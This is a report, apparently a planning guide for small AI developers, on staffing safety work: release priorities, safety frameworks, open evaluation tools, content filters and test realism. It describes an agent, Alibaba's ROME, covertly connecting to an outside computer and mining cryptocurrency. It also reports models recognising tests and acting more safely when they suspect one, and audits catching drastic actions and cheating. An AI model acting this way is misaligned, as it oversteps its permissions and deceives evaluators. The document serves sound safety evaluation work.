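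The filter prevents more harm than any other single task, but the other two together prevent €250,000 of harm and leave half a month to spare. Nobody can estimate such figures precisely, but a rough ranking is usually enough to catch the worst mistakes, such as spending a month on a task that would barely reduce harm.

Some of the most cost-effective safety work is ordinary computer security. In early 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records that included users' chats. DeepSeek could have set up a monitored email address for almost nothing, but it had no security contact, so the researchers had to guess at employees' LinkedIn profiles to report the problem.

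Basic security can even catch behaviour that forward-looking researchers worry about. During training, Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Alibaba's firewall detected this before the research team did.

Research that others can do comes last because a small developer can read the results for free. Once weights are public, outsiders can also study the model. Anzen Research, an independent safety auditor, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for misalignment, honesty, refusals and dangerous knowledge, and published its logs. It asked Moonshot to respond, and responding takes far less work than running the audit.

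Research questions that are urgent and that only the developer can answer should get higher priority. Outsiders can't test a model before release unless the developer gives them access, and they usually can't see the training data. An audit that appears after the weights are public can't prevent that release, though it can influence the next one.

### Applying the order to open and hosted models

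For example, a team of three people with two months before a release has six person-months to divide. Its model is below the EU's systemic-risk tier but is good at programming, so it may also be good at hacking. The split below is based on judgement.

| Work before release | Open weights, person-months | Hosted only, person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Legal checks and documents | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2 | 1.5 |
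| Fine-tuning tests and changes to the training data | 1.5 | 0 |
| Security of the weights and users' data | 0 | 1 |
| Filters, monitoring and practice at withdrawing the model | 1 | 2 |
| Safety advice for people who run their own copies | 0.5 | 0 |
| Forward-looking research | 0 | 0 |

For the open-weight release, the team spends more than half its time finding out what the model can do and changing it if necessary. The team should test a version that no longer refuses anything, because users will soon make one. It should then fine-tune the model for hacking and, if it can get expert help, for biology. It should finish these tests while there is still time to remove training data, publish a weaker model or keep the weights private.

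A hosted preview is a cheap way to gain time to look for misuse before releasing a model's weights. The developer offers the model through its own interface for a few weeks, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. The month of monitoring in the open-weight column covers this preview. The preview won't reveal every kind of misuse, because careful criminals will wait until they can download the weights.

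The advice for people who run their own copies of a model can be short. Guidance on AI agents from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as summarised by TechInformed, recommends deciding who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. A developer could add those five questions to its download page in an afternoon. They would help honest businesses but would not prevent deliberate misuse.

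The hosted model needs more monitoring because the developer can act on what it sees. This ability to act makes a mistake in the capability tests less harmful, although the developer can't take back help a criminal has already received. Theft of the weights or users' data can't be undone, so the team needs to prevent it. If a stronger model is already free to download, the team can spend less on protecting the weights and more on protecting the data.

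Z.ai and Mistral publish weights and also host their models, so they need both columns.

### What Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking before publishing its weights. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, K3, had scored 33%.

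Changing the training data was the right kind of work to put near the top of the list because it affects every copy of the model. A filter on Moonshot's own website would not have covered copies running on other people's computers. No binding national rule in China required the change. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes growing alarm about AI-assisted hacking around the time of the decision, so Moonshot may have acted partly out of concern for its reputation.

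Moonshot also published the unflattering numbers. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this account unusually frank for a product launch. The account shows that a developer behind the frontier can measure a dangerous ability, try to reduce it and report the results. Moonshot has not said how many people this work took.

The size of the reduction is less impressive. Without the data removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from K3 to the new model. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which might put off a user who needs an attack to work the first time, but a patient attacker can try again. The new model still solves more than twice as much of the test as K3 did.

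Most of the increase probably came from general programming skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at finding and fixing faults in software is likely to get better at exploiting them, even if it never sees a guide to hacking. Removing the general programming skill as well would ruin the product and take a useful tool away from defenders.

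The score also doesn't show how long the reduction will last. Someone could collect similar attack material and fine-tune the downloaded model on it. The removal is much more useful if restoring the missing 9.5 points this way takes months and a lot of money than if it takes an afternoon. Moonshot could find out by running the kind of fine-tuning test that Z.ai did not report for hacking.

Outsiders can help with only part of this. Maier noted that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the weights came out. Outsiders can now test the 81%, but the 90.5% apparently belongs to an internal version, so they can't easily confirm how much the data removal achieved. The baseline may have some outside support, since the British and American testers gave K3 32% on a test called ExploitBench, close to Moonshot's 33%, though the two may not have used the same test.

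The jump from 33% to 81% matters more for staffing than the reduction does. It happened in about three months, on the same underlying model and despite a deliberate effort to limit it. A developer that tested K3 thoroughly but treated K3.1 Pro as a minor update would have missed it. Because removing the data once is not enough, someone has to repeat the hacking test on each major update, early enough to change the training or the release.

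## Writing a safety framework that a small team can keep

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk prompts it to act, and what it does in response. The framework determines much of the safety team's workload because it sets, for example, when someone has to repeat a test of a model's hacking ability. A small developer can copy most of the wording of a good framework in a week or two, but carrying it out takes staff every year, so it is important not to promise too much or too little.

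### The parts of a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine common parts.

Each framework covers a list of risks, most commonly help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, starts with only the first two.

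A threshold is the level of ability at which the developer has to take further steps. One of G42's thresholds is the ability to help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so developers use substitute tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, suggests a set of questions about laboratory protocols. Human experts score 79% on it, and GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 57.4%. If a developer set its threshold at 50%, a model that scored 45% would need no further biology tests, while one that scored 55% would need a much fuller evaluation.

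The evaluation schedule sets when tests happen, such as before each release or every six months. Seven of the twelve companies also promise to draw out the model's full ability, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Without that effort, a test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

All twelve companies promise safeguards for released models, such as refusals and filters, and eleven promise to protect the weights from theft. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve describe who is accountable and how they will update their frameworks.

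Among five smaller or later developers, METR found all nine parts only in G42's framework. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, had seven, xAI six, Naver five and the Canadian company Cohere four. The count is only a rough guide, because METR helped G42 with its framework, so G42 could be expected to do well on METR's list. Naver and xAI have also since replaced the versions that METR compared.

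### What five smaller developers promise

The table lists the promises that take up staff time in each company's latest known version.

| Developer | When it tests | Who reviews or decides | Outsiders | Speed of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere (February 2025) | Throughout development, with a final evaluation before launch | Chief Scientist | Security break-in test before major releases | No deadline |
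| Naver (July 2026) | Before and after a service's launch, with more work for high-impact services | AI Safety Center, then the board | Experts advise on evaluations and key decisions | No deadline |
| G42 (February 2025) | Throughout the model's life, in depth if quick tests can't rule out danger | Board of four senior staff | Yearly external review | Incident plan, no public deadline |
| Magic | Coding benchmarks after a training run; danger tests once scores are high enough | Company leadership and board of directors | Advisers may help | Engineers report a crossed threshold "immediately" |
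| xAI (June 2026) | Before wide release, with a full assessment at least yearly | No named decision-maker | Outside audit of security controls | Whatever deadline the law sets |

None of the five publicly commits to a specific number of hours for dealing with an incident. That makes their promises easier to keep but gives a planner little help in deciding how many people should be on call.

A planner should also separate what the team "will" do from what it "may" do. xAI (2026) says it will evaluate its models before wide public release, do a full risk assessment at least once a year and review its security goals yearly. It "may" run smaller tests after a serious incident or when it releases an updated model, so it is unclear how much testing an update gets. An update can change a model a lot. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, more than doubled its predecessor's hacking score.

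xAI has also rewritten its framework twice in about ten months. The August 2025 version, from xAI (2025), had numerical limits. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden biology and chemistry questions, and lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. The honesty limit was hardly strict, but an outsider with access to the test could check it. In December, xAI (2025) published a new version to comply with California's law. The June 2026 version follows the EU Code's vocabulary and refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving numbers for them. A small team should allow time for rewriting of this sort, because laws and models will both change.

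Naver's change was larger. In its first framework, Naver (2024) aimed to test its AI systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) has no fixed interval and no separate category for loss of human control. It instead assesses services by how widely people will use them and how much harm they could do. Naver said that checking each model alone is no longer enough because its products now combine several models, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (Lee, 2026).

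That is a sensible reason for Naver, which puts AI into search and shopping, because the same model can be harmless in a shopping assistant and risky in a medical one. But the new framework specifies no test for biological weapons or hacking, although it builds on the misuse risks in the old one. Under the old schedule, the workload depended mostly on the calendar and the model. Now it grows with every service Naver launches. Product teams do much of this work, with guidance from the AI Safety Center that Naver set up in March 2026, so counting only the Center's staff would leave them out.

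Cohere (2025) has the simplest rule for releases, which is that a new model is safe enough if tests show no significant regressions from the previous one. The rule is easy to apply because the tests already exist, but it has a serious gap. If the previous model's safeguards had a flaw, the next model can have the same flaw and pass. A model that is much better at hacking would also pass, since becoming more capable isn't a regression.

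Cohere chooses not to set thresholds for catastrophic risks. It argues that the research behind them is immature and that studies of biological risk, for instance, often look only at access to information and ignore the other steps needed to make a weapon. It prefers to focus on risks it can measure today. That position was defensible for biology in February 2025, but it is much weaker for hacking now that open models can build working browser attacks, because developers can now measure hacking ability.

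Magic postponed most of its safety work by promising a full system of dangerous-capability tests only once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic will halt further development until they are. This saves a young company from testing models with little programming ability. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 48.8% on a version of the benchmark in 2024, so a competitive coding model would almost certainly exceed 50% today. A company that copied this policy now would be committing to the full, expensive system of tests straight away.

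G42's shortcut is more useful. If its model scores lower on the relevant open benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This lets G42 rely on a difficult evaluation that someone else has already done. The shortcut works well for a developer far behind the frontier but less well for one that is catching up, because it will eventually run out of safe models to compare with its own.

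### A year's work under one framework

METR's template for developers behind the frontier is the easiest to turn into a work plan because it has a lighter stage and a full stage. A developer stays in the lighter stage while its models score below set limits on general benchmarks and separate limits for weapons, hacking and AI research, and have no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions stops being true, the full stage begins immediately.

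The timing in the table comes from the template. The person-month figures and the schedule of two major releases a year are all assumptions.

| Task | Timing in the template | Cheap stage, person-months a year | Full stage, person-months a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run low-cost benchmarks | During development and before release | 2 | 0 (part of the full evaluations) |
| Run full capability evaluations | At least every six months, and after a fourfold rise in effective compute | 0 | 12 |
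| Forecast when the model will cross a threshold | Alongside the tests | 0.5 | 1 |
| Write a safety case for further training | Before scaling up a leading model | 0 | 2 |
| Add safeguards and strengthen security | Before the model reaches the level that needs them | 0 | 8 |
| Publish scores and reports | With each release | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brief an outside auditor | Every three to six months | 0.5 | 0.5 |
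| Help with an audit of compliance | Yearly | 0.5 | 1 |
| Update the framework and handle staff reports of breaches | As needed | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | 26.5 |

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe. In the template, an outside organisation must approve it before training continues.

On these assumptions, the smaller stage takes about 0.4 FTE and the full stage 2.2 FTE. Neither figure includes everyday product safety, legal paperwork or an on-call rota. The largest item in the full stage is two full evaluations at six person-months each. If each took three, the full stage would need 20.5 person-months, still four times as much as the smaller one.

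The eight person-months for safeguards and security could be far too few. For a model that gives real help with chemical or biological weapons, the template requires protection from most cybercrime groups and from the company's own staff. For a model that can automate AI research, it requires its strictest level of security, which is protection from the best state hackers. A company of 40 people could not reach that level in eight person-months, and it probably could not reach it at all.

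Publishing the weights makes this problem worse. Protecting weights from theft is pointless if anyone can download them, so if an open-weight developer's model reaches a level that requires such protection, the developer has to keep it closed. G42's framework, for example, allows open release only at the lowest of its four security levels.

The move from one stage to the other is difficult to staff. If hiring an evaluator takes six months and the model's score on the biology test rises by five points a quarter, the developer has to start hiring when the score is ten points below the threshold. The template's forecasts are meant to provide this warning, but a forecast based on steady progress would have missed Kimi's 48-point jump in three months. So the developer also needs either a contractor who can start at short notice or managers willing to delay the release.

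The developer also has to set the thresholds, because the template leaves the scores blank. It suggests setting the general ones below the frontier of early 2024, a level the best open models passed long ago. Raising a threshold is justified only if there is new evidence that models at the higher score are harmless. Raising it each year just to keep the developer's models in the less demanding stage would make it useless.

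### G42's bought-in framework

A small developer may have nobody who knows how to write thresholds, so it can make sense to buy the expertise. G42 launched its framework in February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*). It said in its announcement that METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risks, had supported the work and helped to shape it. SaferAI's founder went further in a talk on *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), saying that his organisation had co-written the framework.

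G42's framework is more thorough than Cohere's and Naver's. It has two danger thresholds, four levels of safeguards and four levels of security, and it includes tests in languages such as Arabic and Hindi for models built for those languages. G42 must restrict a model's release if it can't provide the necessary safeguards, and pause further development if it can't provide the necessary security.

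G42 put four people on its governance board: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. They review risk assessments and investigate breaches, presumably alongside their other duties. G42's public summary does not identify a team to run the tests or give a number of staff. It does set out a realistic schedule, with governance and basic security in the first six months and red-teaming and monitoring in the next six, which gave the company time to find people.

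A weakness of using outside authors, even competent ones, is that their job ends when the text is finished, and they don't have to run the evaluation in the week before a launch. They may also care more than the client about how the framework compares with others. SaferAI rates companies' frameworks, so it would be rating its own work if it rated G42's.

Even so, staff can carry out a framework that outsiders wrote if they take part before the company publishes it. The developer could have its own engineers run the first round of tests on its latest model while the consultants watch. If the draft allows two weeks and the engineers need seven, the company can change the schedule or hire someone. It should also name a person and a deputy responsible for each commitment. Commitments without an owner will probably be neglected before a launch, when everyone is busy.

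Published results give outsiders the best way to check whether a developer follows its safety framework. G42 promised a transparency report and an external review every year, and a customer who wants to check should ask for the latest of each.

A small team may not need consultants to write the text of its framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain, follows the EU Code closely, and includes sections on evaluation teams and resources. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft, it quotes relevant passages from at least five of those companies. A small team can borrow wording from these sources and spend its consultancy money on the thresholds and the first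 round of tests.

### Developers without a framework

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. The Institute's reviewers gave them a little credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". None of the four seems to have published a framework since then.

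At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a framework for severe risks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and four more joined later. Mistral and Z.ai were among the original signatories, but Alibaba and DeepSeek were not. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so by June 2026 Mistral and Z.ai were about 16 months late. Only 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by December 2025. The commitments were voluntary, and there was no penalty for missing them.

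The EU Code requires a signatory with a systemic-risk model to write a framework and give it to the AI Office. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Of the four, only Mistral has signed. Mistral Large 4 is probably big enough to count as a systemic-risk model, so the Office may already have a framework that the public has never seen.

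A developer without a public framework may still do good safety work, as Z.ai's emergency drills suggest, but outsiders have no way to judge its decisions. For example, nobody outside Z.ai could tell what score on GLM-5's hacking benchmark would have stopped the release.

### A modest promise or an ambitious one

The case for a modest framework is that breaking commitments harms the company. California already requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and regulators or plaintiffs anywhere can use a missed commitment against a company. When the team can't keep one promise, staff also learn to ignore the rest of the document.

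Even the richest laboratories have struggled to keep their safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, in some cases making the decision depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally. In an earlier case, Campos says, Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk, but Campos suspects it was not ready to meet the standard. If he is right, a company with far more security staff than any small developer had promised more than it could deliver on time.

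The argument for an ambitious framework is that a modest promise can be worthless. Cohere could keep its no-regressions rule every year while its models became steadily more dangerous. A model that can hack also poses the same danger to the public whether its developer employs three safety staff or 300. And an ambitious framework helps the safety team argue for money. A head of safety is more likely to get a biologist if the company has publicly committed to testing for biological risks.

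The argument for a modest framework is convincing for a weak model. The team behind a translation model or a model like Apertus can run tests that take little work before each release, compare the results with published ones and promise little else. It should keep firm thresholds in the framework so that its commitments increase if the model becomes more capable. For Kimi, GLM or Mistral Large 4, a framework that needs 0.4 FTE would be easy to keep but leave out most of the work that matters.

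Developers with a strong model and a small team can promise fewer tests than a large laboratory, but they should be strict about delaying the release when a test is missing or late, or when its result is alarming. Keeping this promise takes almost no staff time, but delays lose sales and upset the chief executive, which is presumably why larger companies have been backing away from similar pledges. The framework should therefore name someone who can hold a release and whose bonus does not depend on the launch date.

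## Using open evaluations and tools

A small team can run many of the tests in its safety framework with free software. Governments, universities, non-profits and even competitors publish programs for running tests, the test questions, tools that hold simulated conversations with a model, and filters that block harmful text. Using these saves the team most of the engineering, but specialists still have to do most of their own work.

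### Evaluation software

The usual starting point is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. It gives a model each question or task, lets the model use tools where the test requires them, scores the result and keeps a log. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests, according to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, released the latest version of Inspect Evals, *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, on 23 November 2026.

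Professional testers use Inspect too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo wrote in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it expected Inspect to gain features that "would take us months to build ourselves". It also expected to spend weeks moving its old tests across, which a new team with no existing tests would not need to do.

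The ready-made tests vary in quality. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal by the collection's previous maintainers, reported that staff at AISI and CAISI were checking the tests themselves because they didn't fully trust them. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example because a tool was set up badly or the model had cheated. Arcadia was asking for money to fix these problems, so it had a reason to stress them, but the complaints came from its users. At the time, its main contract paid for 1.2 FTE to maintain more than 90 tests.

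### Public benchmarks

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford, was an early attempt at a standard set of safety tests. It combined five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It is now a poor choice as a main test. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since 1 June 2026, they will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards, and existing tests may break.

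Four of the five benchmarks are also saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. Stanford AIMS's catalogue lists these four as *HarmBench*, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*. They can still expose a weak model. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok 4 averaged 0.84 out of 1 but scored only 0.40 on HarmBench. A developer that looked only at the average would miss the HarmBench score, which is bad because HELM's version sends each harmful request directly, without a jailbreak.

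AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is larger. It covers 12 kinds of hazard and has 12,000 public practice prompts per language, plus another 12,000 private ones for an official test. Models are graded against a reference system, and "Good" means giving between half and one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference. If the reference answered 2% of prompts badly, a model could give up to 360 bad answers to 12,000 prompts and still be graded "Good".

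The AILuminate safety test covers only single questions and answers, without deliberate attacks. In a separate jailbreak test, which is still a draft, MLCommons found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in the ordinary test. A good AILuminate grade is therefore useful evidence of how a model will respond to ordinary customers, but weak evidence of how it will respond to criminals.

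### Automated audits

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, can test how a model behaves over a long conversation, which a fixed list of questions can't show. One AI model, the "auditor", plays the user and simulates the tools for the model being tested. Another, the "judge", then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or help with misuse. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort".

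Petri is in active development. Anthropic handed it to the non-profit Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0 came out at the same time, with an add-on called Dish that runs the audit with a model's real instructions and surrounding software. The change of owner should make the results easier for Anthropic's competitors to accept.

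Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute values depend on how many of the 181 scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. A developer should therefore run the same scenarios on its previous model and a competitor's. Even then, *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that the auditor invents new details in each run, so two runs of one scenario may not be comparable.

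Someone also has to read the transcripts. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer unrequested drastic actions. The transcripts suggested that some models had simply not noticed the content meant to tempt them, because it now came later and among more ordinary material. Without the transcripts, the drop would have looked like an improvement.

### Content filters

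Meta's content filter, Llama Guard 4, sorts text and images into a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy the developer has written and reasons about whether a message breaks it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that this reasoning is slow, and that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-written policies for teenage users, which save developers some drafting.

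Mistral's Shieldstral, from August 2026, also accepts written policies but answers each question with a single yes or no. It has 3 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Shieldstral* that it and the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard both score 84.9% on standard text tests. On policies designed to differ from Shieldstral's training categories, it scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%. A busy service could use Shieldstral on every message and send the doubtful ones to the slower gpt-oss-safeguard, much as OpenAI does with its own filters. Mistral doesn't host Shieldstral, according to its *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so the developer has to run it.

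ROOST, a non-profit that launched with $28 million, provides free software for the work around the filter. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* describes a small team using Coop, ROOST's child-safety software. Another ROOST tool, Osprey, processes more than 50 million events a day for organisations such as the social network Bluesky. These tools come from social media, so an AI developer would probably have to adapt them.

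Even a good filter creates work for staff. Suppose a service handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its filter catches 90% of the harmful messages but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, it will flag 90 harmful messages and about 2,000 harmless ones each day. If staff check every flag and one person can check 400 a day, the service needs about five reviewers. A small team would have to block flagged messages automatically, accept that this will annoy some customers, and review only the most serious categories.

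SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes a filter that runs alongside the main model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out. If half of all misuse happens on copies without the filter, and the filter catches 90% of the other half on the developer's own site, it catches 45% overall. Shieldstral still gives some support to Mistral's argument that business customers can add their own controls.

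### Languages other than English

Many non-frontier developers exist partly to serve languages other than English, and open tools are often weaker in those languages. The table uses F1 scores from the download page for Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. An F1 score falls when a filter misses harmful text or flags harmless text. The English column averages the scores from five sets of prompts.

| Filter | English prompts | PolyGuard prompts, 17 languages | RTP-LX prompts, 28 languages |
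|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral, 3B | 87.8 | 84.6 | 70.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 86.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 73.7 | 62.1 | 43.9 |

The columns use different prompts, so language explains only part of the gap. Mistral also ran the comparison itself. Still, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard look equally good in English but are nearly 14 points apart on RTP-LX, so a developer shouldn't choose a filter based on its English score. The developer should collect a few hundred real messages in its own languages, have native speakers label them, and test each filter on them.

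Benchmarks have a similar gap. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* says that today's benchmarks were largely built for English text. AILuminate has public results in English and French, but a Swiss institute also needs German and Italian. Tests in other languages can also contain faults for months. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* came out in December 2025, and a correction the following June reported that a bug had left out context that some questions depended on.

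Building a new benchmark takes a lot of work. For the GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks, which yielded 4,216 verified tests. A developer with a few staff can't repeat that, so it should look for existing work first, perhaps starting with the literature review *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026).

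### One test from start to finish

Suppose that before publishing its new model's weights, a company of 40 people assigns one engineer to find out whether the model can hack.

Installing Inspect Evals takes one command and about 100 GB of disk space, and some tests need 32 GB of memory. Setting up an isolated computer for the model to work on is harder, because a hacking test involves real attack code. AISI's playbook explains how to do this and links to the code where AISI has published it.

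To connect the model, the engineer runs it with vLLM, a common program for serving open-weight models, and types a command naming the model and the test. Testing a well-known model first is worthwhile because the engineer can compare its score with a published result. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that the maintainers of Inspect Evals expect a new test to come within 5% of the published result. The maintainers often have to investigate larger differences, because researchers leave out details such as the exact settings.

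Next, the engineer has to choose tests that match the risk. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, is a reasonable choice, and CAISI based its own version on the one in Inspect Evals. A test of refusals such as AgentHarm instead measures whether the model will agree to help. A model that refuses the Cybench tasks may score zero even if it is capable of hacking. If the model solves nearly all of them, the test is too easy and the engineer needs a harder one.

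Getting the model's best performance takes the most skill. Abbas and colleagues ran models without special prompts or extra tools to keep comparisons consistent. An attacker would use both and try repeatedly. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The default score is therefore a minimum, and someone who understands hacking has to work out how much better an attacker could do with the model.

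Inspect can automatically grade a hacking challenge that has one right answer, such as a hidden password, but free-text answers are harder to grade. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how 35 models' answers to harmful requests changed with the framing. A grader that looked for keywords found one significant change in 140 comparisons, while a language model grading the same experiment found 21. Whichever grader they use, the engineer should read a sample of the logs to check for broken tools, hidden refusals and cheating.

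The score then needs an error margin. If the new model solves 16 of 40 tasks, or 40%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 55%. The old model solved 9. If the engineer treats the two results as unrelated, the interval for the change runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 38. But both models were given the same tasks, so the engineer can compare them task by task without rerunning anything. If the new model solved eight tasks that the old one failed and failed one that the old one solved, the interval narrows to a rise of about 4 to 31 points, so the improvement is probably real.

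To act on an evaluation result, which no software can do, the developer needs the thresholds in its safety framework and the person it has named to hold a release.

### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

Public test questions end up in training data. A model that has memorised a fifth of the answers and would get half of the rest right scores 60% instead of 50%. On a test of hacking or biology, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. On a test of refusals, it makes the model look safer than it is, which is worse. A developer that trained its own model can search the training data for the questions. Outsiders usually can't, and a developer that fine-tuned someone else's model may not be able to either.

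Models can also recognise that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89 on AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5.

The smaller open-weight models that many non-frontier developers build are worse at this. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. When the researchers prevented the question format from revealing the answer, the best score fell to 0.622, so some models had mostly been recognising benchmark formatting.

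Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests normally, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The models may just become more careful when a prompt stresses that the answer matters.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% where it didn't. If it suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, and suspicion caused the whole difference, the measured unsafe rate would be 36% instead of 39%. That error is modest, but it would be larger if the model often suspected a test without mentioning it. But suspicion may not be the cause, since an obvious hazard could make a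 model both more suspicious and more careful.

More realistic tests help a little. Two changes in Petri 2.0 together led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed signs of recognising a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tools and code. Their measure of how closely the audits resemble real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but most audits were still easy to spot. The rate of cheating on tasks did not change significantly. A company with its own chatbot already has this kind of material, but an institute that only publishes weights may have none.

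### Why the biological weapons tests are not fully public

The most sensitive tests are dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs detailed questions about the difficult steps and an answer key. Anyone who had both would have part of the instructions. Published answers would also end up in training data, which could invalidate the test and teach later models the material. Some of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified.

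Public substitutes exist, such as the questions on laboratory protocols in METR's template. They are most useful when a model does badly. A model that can't troubleshoot an ordinary experiment, even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, is unlikely to guide a beginner through a much harder one. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know the textbook answer without being able to help someone whose experiment keeps failing.

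A small developer with a high-scoring model therefore can't settle the question alone. It can hire a biologist to judge the model's answers, but the biologist would still lack the restricted questions, results from human experts for comparison, and probably a laboratory where volunteers could try the tasks with and without the model. Abbas and colleagues note that there is no standard way to get access to private test sets, so the developer has to negotiate for each one separately. Until an outside body with access has run the tests, the developer should treat the risk as unresolved. A skilled team can assess much more of the hacking risk on its own.

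### How much time the tools save

No one seems to have measured the saving for a small developer. The estimate below is for a first major release by a team that wants eight public tests, one automated audit and one content filter. It assumes that the company already has engineers who can run the model.

| Work | Built in-house, person-months | With open tools, person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Software to run, isolate and log tests | 3 | 0.5 |
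| Getting eight tests to work | 4 | 1 |
| Audit in simulated conversations | 2 | 0.5 |
| Content filter | 3 | 0.5 |
| Getting the model's best performance | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reading logs and checking grades | 1 | 1 |
| Specialists' judgement on hacking and biology | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision and report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 15.5 | 6 |

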